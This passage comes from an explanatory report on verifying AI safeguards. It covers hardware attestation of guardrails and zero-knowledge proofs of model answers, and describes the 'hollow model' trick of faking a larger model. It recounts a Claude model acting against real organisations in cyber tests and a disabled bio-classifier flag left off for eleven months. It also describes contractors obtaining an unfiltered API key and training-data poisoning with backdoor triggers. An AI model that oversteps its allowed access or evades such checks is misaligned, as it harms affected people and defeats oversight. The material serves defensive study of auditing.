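In the experiment, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The measured program sent each text to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, and acted on the verdict it returned. The proof therefore covered the program but not the classifier. Jin and colleagues say the program can verify that it has reached the genuine service, and leave users to decide whether to trust that service. This is a real gap, because some resellers of model access have secretly substituted other models.

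A developer could close this gap by running the classifier on attested hardware as well. Until recently this was impractical for large models, which need graphics processors (GPUs), but Nvidia now sells GPUs with a confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote user checks two reports, one on the software in the main processor's TEE and one on the GPU. The link between the two chips is encrypted, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both reports pass.

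This mode reduces throughput less when the GPU is busier. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on Nvidia's H100, in which throughput fell by 2.9% when the GPU handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

The private agent is another weak point because it shares the enclave with the guardrail, and the measurement doesn't cover it. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands, the agent could switch off the guardrail without changing m, because the TEE measured the program before the agent was loaded. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting developers to prompts, which can't run as code, but that would rule out agents with custom software.

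Parents also need a source for the correct value of m. They could download the guardrail's code, build the program and hash it themselves, but in practice someone else will do it for them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes the standard division of labour, in which a verifier compares the evidence with known good measurements and a relying party acts on the result. If the homework company supplies the app that makes the comparison, the parents still have to trust the company, so the app has to come from someone else or at least be open to inspection.

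Finally, a guardrail may be inaccurate even if a proof shows that it ran. A proof would still be valid for every unsafe example that Llama Guard 3 missed, and for the mistakes of Loki, which caught 81% of the false answers but also flagged 39% of the true ones.

Because a guardrail can run without making a system safe, Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for proofs of guardrails that have done well in public benchmarks and red-team tests. Few users will evaluate a guardrail themselves, so most would be trusting the judgement of the people who do.

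### Trusting the hardware's maker

With Proof-of-Guardrail, users rely on the platform that measures the program and holds the signing key, rather than the developer, to confirm that the guardrail ran. In this experiment, that platform was Amazon. With Intel's version of the technology, the chain of signatures leads back to Intel. For a small company's chatbot, relying on Amazon is a clear improvement, because Amazon has much more to lose from a false attestation than the company does, and little to gain.

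*PAL*M* (2026), which uses TEEs to attest to properties of AI models, makes the usual assumptions that the attacker may control the host computer, including its disks and the software that starts the TEE, but that the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU work as described. The paper also warns that side channels, such as the timing of a computation, can leak keys.

Physical attacks are more worrying. *πCreds* (2026) reports that attackers can extract a signing key by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory, and that this "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". Anyone with the key could sign any measurement and any answer without running the guardrail. The manufacturers don't promise protection against such attacks.

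Attestation is weakest where the provider under suspicion also owns the hardware, because the attack requires physical access. The homework company rents its computer from Amazon and has no such access, so it would need help from inside Amazon. A large AI provider with its own data centres already has access. It could place its servers with an independent host or let outsiders inspect them, but users would then have to trust the host or the inspectors.

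### Attesting to a test result

Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't suit companies that keep their classifiers secret, such as Anthropic. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks on trusted hardware instead. The developer doesn't have to reveal the model to the auditor, and the auditor can keep sensitive test data private. Users can then verify that the model they are talking to is the one that passed.

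A signed test result is closer to what users want to know, because it is evidence that a protection works and not only that it ran. The same approach can attest to other facts about a model, including which data it was trained on. But a signed result is only as informative as the benchmark. If the benchmark contains only old jailbreaks, the result doesn't show whether the model resists new ones. Each new version of the model also needs a new audit, whereas a developer using Proof-of-Guardrail can keep changing the agent with the same measured guardrail.

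The hardware's maker must again be trustworthy, and so must whoever chose the tests. The two methods could be combined, so that an attested audit measures a guardrail's error rates and an attestation with each answer then shows that the audited guardrail ran.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists the properties it needs: an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

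For language models, the statement is that a particular answer came from a particular set of secret weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture, A, which specifies such things as the number and size of its layers.
2. It also publishes a commitment to the weights, Com(W). Like a hash, the commitment reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the provider can't change them later without anyone noticing.
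3. The user sends a request, x, and receives an answer, y, with a proof, π.
4. The user's software runs Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π), which accepts or rejects.

The checking software accepts the proof only if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture produce output y from input x. The user relies on the mathematics and this software, so no chip maker, cloud company or auditor has to vouch for the computation.

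A short proof can cover billions of calculations because the prover turns them into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points. If a false claim leads to two different polynomials of degree one billion, and the verifier compares them at one point chosen at random from 2¹⁹² possibilities, the chance of a false match is less than 1 in 10⁴⁸. Real systems chain many such checks and add steps to hide the model's weights.

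A proof of this kind covers everything in the committed weights, including the model's trained refusals. A separate safety classifier has its own weights, so it needs its own commitment and proof.

### The cost of proving an answer

Proving a model's arithmetic takes much longer than performing it. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) puts the time for running the model without a proof at under 0.1 seconds per token, so the model could have written more than 8,000 tokens in those 803 seconds. The proof is small, around 200 kilobytes, so the burden falls on the provider rather than the user.

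*NanoZK* (2026) proposes proving a model's computation layer by layer. It identifies the difficult parts as steps such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. These steps aren't made up of plain additions and multiplications, so they don't translate directly into the equations that a proof uses.

Later systems handle much larger models. Song reports that another team's system, FlashProve, proves answers from a model with 400 billion parameters. Each GPU still spends 71 to 93 times as long on the proof as an ordinary eight-GPU service takes to read the prompt.

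### The gap between the proved model and the running one

A less obvious problem is that these proofs describe a slightly different model from the one that answers users. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while GPUs use floating-point numbers and round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. zkLLM and FlashProve therefore prove the calculations of a whole-number version of the model.

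The whole-number version usually agrees with the running model, but rounding can change the result. Suppose the running model scores the next word "yes" at 5.001 and "no" at 5.000, so it writes "yes". In the whole-number version, rounding shifts the first score to 4.999, and "no" wins. The provider then can't prove the answer it gave, even though it behaved honestly. In one system that Song cites, the whole-number version chose the same token as the ordinary model only about 85% of the time.

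Failed proofs can also leak information about the model's hidden internal values, because those values affect whether a proof fails. Song calculates that even if only about one honest answer in a million failed this way, someone who sent a million requests could learn something about those values.

### How FlashProve-Next closes the gap

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, checks the calculations that the GPU actually performed. It also covers hidden system prompts, which often contain safety instructions. It works in four stages:

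1. The provider publishes a commitment, called a model_id, to the deployed weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rules for choosing tokens.
2. The model answers users as usual, while added software records the inputs and outputs of each block of calculation.
3. After the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record. A procedure that the provider can't steer then picks blocks and generated tokens at random, with expensive blocks more likely to come up.
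4. The provider proves in zero knowledge that each chosen block gave the right output for its recorded input, within the rounding error that the hardware should produce.

Checking one small block at a time stops rounding errors from building up. When Song tried checking a whole layer of a small Qwen model at once, the permitted error was about 10⁸⁷ times the size of the change the layer made, so practically any output would have passed.

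If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

Song's system makes 105 checks each on the processing of the input, the computation behind the answer and the choice of tokens. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance of passing all 105 checks is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. Song uses so many checks because a dishonest provider could discard unlucky proofs and try again. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance that one would pass is about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

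By default, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or tokens in one of these groups are wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 checks instead of 315 and makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money affect almost all of the computation. In tests, using a smaller model or storing the weights with less precision made all of the computation count as wrong when the count included the earlier steps that each result depended on.

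Some unusual ways to cheat remain. In one that Song calls prefix collapse, the provider replaces much of the work of reading the prompt with zeros that look consistent wherever the system checks them. This could save an estimated 70% of that work. Song hasn't measured how badly it would damage the answers, and leaves it out of the guarantee because preventing it would add too much overhead.

### What FlashProve-Next has shown so far

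A model with 0.6 billion parameters generated an answer in 3.84 seconds, and the full set of 315 checks on that answer took 3,878 seconds on a desktop graphics card. A newer version takes 570 seconds on a workstation card, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. It needs fewer checks because an outsider supplies the random choices after the provider commits to its record, which stops the provider from retrying. The proof is 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor verifies it in about 11 seconds.

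In a test with a reduced number of checks, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest or altered ones. These included proofs for a model with lower-precision weights, a changed system prompt and an edited answer. Across 1.85 million blocks from five models, every honest calculation fell within the rounding limits. But with the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in one measurement fell outside the limits, so an honest provider would have failed verification. The setting that fixes this reduced speed by 1% to 3%.

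Song has proved the sampling mathematics in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but hasn't yet formally linked those theorems to the code that builds the checks. The largest model with a complete proof of a whole answer has 4 billion parameters, and that run used only six checks. A provider would pay much more to produce such proofs for far larger models.

Song keeps costs down by proving only about 1% of answers, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. If the provider cheated on every answer, 300 answers would give a 95% chance of at least one audit that could expose it. If it cheated on one answer in a hundred, reaching the same chance would take about 30,000 answers. Random audits can therefore deter a provider from routinely running a cheaper model, but a parent can't use them to check whether the answer on the screen is genuine.

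FlashProve-Next leaves external classifiers out of its first version, so a provider could switch off its safety classifier and still produce valid proofs for every answer. Song says a provider could cover the classifier by publishing a separate commitment for it.

### A valid proof for a hollow model

Gong and colleagues found a different weakness in systems such as zkLLM, where the architecture is public and the weights are secret. A provider can advertise a large model, run a small one, and still produce valid proofs by filling the large model's architecture with weights that do nothing.

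One version of the attack adds empty layers. In a typical language model, each part of a layer calculates a change and adds it to its input:

output = x + F(x)

If a layer outputs x + F(x) and all the weights in F are zero, its output equals its input. A provider with a six-layer model can add six such layers, commit to the result and advertise twelve. Both models give the same answers, so the provider runs only the original six layers when it serves customers. If a customer later asks for a proof, the provider fills in the added layers' values by copying their inputs.

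Another version makes the model look wider by repeating its internal values. Models regularly rescale these values using their average and spread, and repetition changes neither. For example, (1, 3) and (1, 3, 1, 3) both have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The provider sets the weights so that each copy goes through the same computation and the copies merge at the end.

The researchers tried both together on a small model with six layers and a width of 512, which they presented as having twelve layers and a width of 1,024. The disguised model took no longer to serve than the original, while a real model of the advertised size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. The proofs for the disguised model and the real larger model were the same size, 88.3 kilobytes.

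The proof correctly shows that the committed weights produce the answer under the advertised architecture. Customers are wrong to take it as evidence of how much work the provider did. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, which says such proofs contain the model's size and confirm "that a certain computation has been done".

The paper's reviewers doubted that providers would have much reason to exaggerate a model's size, since customers judge a model mostly by its answers. A small exaggeration would save little money, and a large one might show in the quality of the answers. That objection is fair for model size but weaker for safety. A provider could commit to weights with no safety training, and its proofs would be just as valid. Ordinary users might not notice for months, because they rarely ask for anything a model should refuse.

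Requiring a proof that the weights aren't zero would add a lot of computation, and Gong and colleagues expect that attackers could design non-zero weights that do just as little. They also suggest surprise tests and trusted hardware. FlashProve-Next doesn't address the question of size, because it keeps the architecture secret and customers have to rely on the official model_id. To give customers a reason to believe that this model_id belongs to a model with working safeguards, someone has to test the model and publish the result together with the model's commitment. Users therefore depend on a tester even with the most demanding proof.

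### What companies offer now

The hardware for attestation is already on the market. Amazon rents out Nitro Enclaves, and Nvidia offers confidential computing on its H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. Jin and colleagues have published their code, so the homework company could build a version of Proof-of-Guardrail today, but parents can't add it without the company's help.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses in production, but this doesn't mean that a finished service exists or that it would withstand a dishonest operator. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

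Zero-knowledge proofs are further from the market. Gong and colleagues know of no company that sells real-time proofs of language-model answers. AEX is still a prototype that uses a simulated provider. *NanoZK* describes contracts as the only current deterrent to providers secretly swapping models.

| Method | What it proves | Who must still be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt (AEX) | The signer vouched for this request and answer | The signer, usually the provider | About a millisecond to check |
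| Proof-of-Guardrail | A published guardrail program handled this answer | The hardware or cloud platform, and any outside service the guardrail calls | 25–38% more time per step; a computer 18.5 times as expensive |
| Attestable audit | The model in use passed certain tests | The hardware's maker and whoever chose the tests | A new audit for each version |
| Full zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | A whole-number version of the committed model gives this answer | Nobody for the calculation; the provider or a tester for what the weights contain | 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model |
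| Sampled zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve-Next) | Less than half of the computation and tokens departed from the committed model | The same, plus whoever supplies the random choices in the faster version | About 100 times the answer's own running time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model |

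## Relying on someone else to check

Few users will verify an attestation or compare a service's answers with a reference model's. For most protections, they rely on someone else's judgement. How much they should trust it depends on whether the checker could see enough, was free to report a failure, and would face consequences for a mistake.

Suppose the homework helper's website carries a badge from the company's guardrail supplier. The supplier probably knows the filter better than anyone, but it doesn't know how the homework company installed it or whether it still runs. It would also risk losing a customer by announcing a failure. The supplier is vouching for its product without checking the filter in use, so the filter is still an unverifiable third-party measure.

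### Six tests for a checker

Anyone deciding whether to trust a checker can ask six questions:

- Is the checker independent of the company? According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry.
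- Can it see evidence that the public can't, such as settings, logs and the model without its safeguards?
- Can it publish a bad result without the company's permission?
- Does it owe a duty to users, or only to whoever pays it?
- Does it keep checking after its first report?
- Does it lose anything if it is wrong?

| Test | Guardrail supplier | Paid auditor | Government institute | The provider itself |
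|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No, it sells the product | Partial, since the company pays | Yes from the company, less so from politics | None |
| Non-public evidence | Its own filter, seldom the whole service | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the company grants or the law compels | Everything |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, but little reason to publish failures | Depends on the contract | Usually, within security limits | Complete, including the freedom to stay silent |
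| Duty to the user | Mainly to its customer, the provider | Mainly to the company | To the public | Contract and consumer law |
| Continued checking | Of its product | Only while the company keeps paying | When staff have time | Possible at all hours |
| Penalty for error | Lost sales | Lost reputation | Political criticism | Lost customers, lawsuits |

A paid auditor's assessment depends heavily on a contract that users never see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A company could also look for a lenient auditor. The researchers therefore propose standard terms of engagement and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees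 the auditors of listed companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have relevant experience but also a professional interest in the demand for audits.

Government institutes don't need fees from the companies whose models they test. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI published a report on cybersecurity tests in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so its report also exposed a weakness in its own practice, which it has since changed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its own risk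 assessment ten days later, but it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of these tests. UK AISI was able to publish an embarrassing result before Anthropic had investigated it. An institute can still run short of time, as UK AISI did with Fable 5's final safeguards.

The provider has the best access to its own system but is the least independent checker. Anthropic sought some independence by having an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of its risk assessment, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It found the section on misalignment largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized the complete redaction of an incident. Anthropic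 published these criticisms and called them fair, but released the assessment without the fuller treatment it agreed would have been worthwhile. A self-review can find real problems, but Anthropic had trained the reviewer and decided what to do about the findings.

### The eleven-month gap

The same assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), disclosed a safeguard failure that neither the company nor anyone outside it had noticed for almost a year. The failure involved human feedback work, in which people are paid to converse with a model and rate its answers so that the developer can improve it. Outside vendors recruit many of these people.

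In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

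The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. In Anthropic's words, such traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Had the logging stayed on, reviewers would have seen dangerous requests going through unblocked and could have asked why. Instead, the records looked the same as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

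Vendors vetted the people on the platforms, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have given enough access.

Anthropic also learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was available for about two weeks with no blocking classifiers for biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

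### What Anthropic's review could establish

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. Under the 30-day retention it now applies to Fable 5, most of the evidence would have been gone. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
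|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not part of the manual review |
| Contractors' red-team exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects serious help with a weapon to take repeated exchanges over weeks.

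The finding is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full. It is weaker for the red-team exercises, where Anthropic suggests in a footnote that an attacker would have hidden. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 35 cases among the 378. Reading more of them might not have settled the matter, because a dangerous question looks the same whether a red-teamer asks it for work or uses the work as cover. The search would also have missed any harmful transcripts that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

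Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), disputes the argument from short conversations, because an attacker who already has most of what a weapon needs may be stuck on one problem that a single good answer could solve. He thinks Anthropic is right to worry most that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". He also says that when someone claims a jailbreak got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they found a route with no classifiers on it.

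Anthropic has also changed its February 2026 risk rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". Its first Risk Report, published that month while the gap was still open, had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a response to the incidents in cybersecurity tests, describes controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, as well as wider monitoring of internal use. Those controls address the same kind of mistake, in which a setting meant for a special case removes protection from ordinary work.

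### Which checks could have caught it

Most of the checks that outsiders normally rely on would have missed this gap.

| Check | Could it have found the gap? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Users or red teams testing the public Claude | No | Their requests took a different route |
| Watching the classifier's alerts | No | The flag had silenced them |
| Reviewing the text of February's Risk Report | Probably not | The text left out the platforms |
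| An attestation with each answer | Only if the vendors' software checked for it | Nobody else received those answers |
| A known harmful test request sent through every route | Yes | The request would have gone through unblocked |
| Comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier verdicts | Yes | There would have been millions of exchanges with no verdict |
| An auditor with the settings and a full list of routes | Yes, if the auditor looked at the vendors | The flag was in the settings |

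The contractors were best placed to notice the missing blocks. Some were paid to ask dangerous questions and were never blocked, but they had little reason to know that they should have been.

Of the effective checks, sending a test request takes the least effort. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the engineering failures, recommends regularly feeding filters material they should stop, and treating a filter as broken as soon as one sample gets through. A daily test request on the contractors' platforms could have shortened the gap from eleven months to a day. If the request had been sent only through the public service, it would have been blocked every day, wrongly suggesting that the contractors' platforms were also protected. The commentary also recommends that developers keep logging separate from blocking, so that no single switch can remove both a safeguard and the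 record showing that it is missing.

Even an auditor inside the company can miss a failure outside the assignment. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's own staff and agents use its models. ai.rud.is reports that the attacks revealed several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. But the assignment did not cover the contractors' traffic, and the gap there stayed open until April.

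An audit can also expose a gap before the auditor has looked at anything, because the company has to gather the evidence. Anthropic first disclosed three break-ins by Claude, and the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether those were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### What each level of audit supports

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

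| Level | Basis | What a clean result supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Conclusions about a particular system, provided that information is right | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Broader conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
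| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a wider view of systems and processes | Stronger conclusions about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a dishonest company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit of the public Claude in January 2026 could have correctly found that its biological classifiers worked, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic's classifiers ran on all its traffic. Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of error, in which people draw a conclusion about the whole from one component. They want auditors to look beyond a company's public products to its internal uses of a model, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. An AAL-2 audit with that scope would have been more likely to reach the vendors' platforms.

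A higher assurance level wouldn't necessarily have exposed the gap. AAL-4 is designed to rule out serious deception, but Anthropic staff could have told an auditor in good faith that the classifiers were on. To catch an honest mistake, the auditor has to test the safeguard as well as the staff's honesty.

Every level also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Slow-moving matters such as governance would be reviewed periodically, with an extra review after a new release or serious incident, and software would continuously check for changed settings. Under this scheme, an audit completed in April 2025 would have needed renewal in May, when Anthropic deployed its new classifiers and the gap opened.

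The auditors would give full results to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shorter or redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Parents choosing a homework helper could use the published level as a warning about how much the auditor had assumed, but not to judge how good the auditor was.

### Evaluators inside the companies

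Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

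*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. If it does so, readers will at least know that something is missing and whether METR objected.

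METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The reviewers report that Anthropic did neither, and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. A November review of another section drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, whereas the terms announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

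These reviews contain real disagreement. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI models automating research was very low. METR kept that verdict in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's conclusion.

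SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence and enough staff, and because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

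METR's published criticism is good evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. However, METR has no authority to make Anthropic act on its objections. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have a regulator's legal powers behind them. Working in Anthropic's offices improves METR's access, though it may also strengthen the social ties that worry critics. And six people can't examine everything, so they could easily overlook another flag on another vendor's platform.

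OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A month's delay does little harm to a study of how the company makes decisions, but it could make a finding about a classifier useless to the people relying on that classifier in the meantime. Having four assessors reduces dependence on any one of them, but it could also leave gaps between their scopes unless somebody is responsible for what falls outside all four.

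On the six tests, embedded evaluators do well on access and fairly well on publication. They are better placed than an occasional auditor to keep checking. Their independence is debatable, and they have little to lose except their reputation if they make an honest mistake. Their duty to users is mostly moral, since a parent who relied on a mistaken report would have no obvious legal claim against them.

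### Checking a company against its own rules

A compliance review asks whether a company has followed its published safety framework. Most frameworks give outsiders little basis for checking this. Brundage and colleagues find that current practice peaks at AAL-1, which is a fair measure of how far outside verification has progressed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), however, has provisions on how to choose external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews should contain.

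Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. METR did review parts of that report, but this can't show that the rest is sound. Neither METR review focused on the biological-weapons section, where the eleven-month gap appears.

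The rules can also change between reviews. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give those attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A reviewer who checked only the current wording could report full compliance, even though the old wording might well have led to a different answer.

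There can be good reasons for such a change, such as old wording that was too vague to apply. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross one. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company will alter the threshold or find a way round it. When a rule has changed since the last compliance review, the next review should therefore report the result under both the old rule and the new one. Otherwise a clean result may show only that the company has adjusted its framework to fit its models.

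### Private audits and public tests

The case for confidential audits is strong. Some evidence would help attackers if published. The August Risk Report withholds specific ways of avoiding Anthropic's internal monitoring, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models. It also withholds caveats on six of the ten controls that protect the model's weights, and does not identify the six. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can examine such weaknesses without making them public. Companies will also show an auditor trade secrets and customer records that they would never publish.

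The drawback is that readers have to believe the auditor. If METR reports that a safeguard is adequate based on data that nobody else is allowed to see, other researchers can't check its reasoning for mistakes. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in 2026 for safety cases that the public can repeat. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

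A repeatable safety case has to include its test requests, grading rules and software, and name the exact version of the system. A rival company, a university or a parent with some technical skill could then run the same tests and get much the same result. The checker's independence would matter less, because anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test. People could also repeat it after each update, which addresses the problem of outdated audits.

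Publishing some tests spoils them, however, because developers can tune their safeguards to the published requests. Other requests are too dangerous to publish. Public tests are also limited to what the public can access. Nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated its search of the contractors' conversations without reading what 50,000 people had typed.

Auditors can make parts of a confidential audit repeatable. They could publish the method and a set of harmless examples, keep the dangerous requests secret, and publish a hash of the secret set before testing begins, so that nobody can change the requests later without being detected. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the work in private. Attestable audits could add evidence that the tested model is the one in service. Readers would still have to trust someone, but not just a single organisation.

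Who should check a claim depends on the claim. Anyone can test whether the homework helper refuses to give betting tips, so its maker has little excuse for keeping that test private. Checking whether the filter runs on every conversation, including those that reach the model through a vendor or a test account, requires looking at settings and logs. Parents need someone inside to do that, and that person must be free to tell them if the filter misses some conversations.

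## Reporting where training data came from

Settings and logs show how a model runs, but the information it can provide, and some of its refusals, depend on text the developer collected long before release. A provenance record describes where that text came from, under what terms, and how the developer processed it. The developer can publish the record, show it to an auditor or keep it secret.

### What a provenance record contains

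If a developer trains a model partly on an archive of scientific papers, a useful record of that archive would have at least six entries.

| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A university archive, with the exact version | It shows who could have added or changed papers |
| Licence | Free reuse with credit to the author | It shows whether the owners agreed |
| Date | Collected in March 2026 | It shows whether a known case of tampering came before or after |
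| Collection method | The developer's own crawler downloaded the files | It shows whose hands the text passed through |
| Filtering | A classifier removed papers on making viruses more infectious | It shows whether dangerous material is gone |
| Synthetic share | Another model wrote 10% of the text | That model's flaws may have carried over |

Filtering matters most for direct misuse. Someone who downloads a model can easily undo its refusals, but teaching it what the developer filtered out takes more work. An attacker could still paste the missing papers into a prompt or train the model on them. The entry "We filtered the data for safety" is too vague, because readers need to know what the developer filtered for, how much text it removed, and how much dangerous text the filter missed.

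Source, date and collection method matter more for indirect misuse. For example, an attacker can buy domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses and replace their content. If the dataset's record includes a hash of each page as the publisher first saw it, a developer who downloads a replaced page will get a different hash and can discard the page.

### How few documents it takes to poison a model

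Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training material. Attackers often do this to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because testers don't know the phrase.

Earlier researchers assumed that, to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents of that length were enough. The researchers came from Anthropic, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

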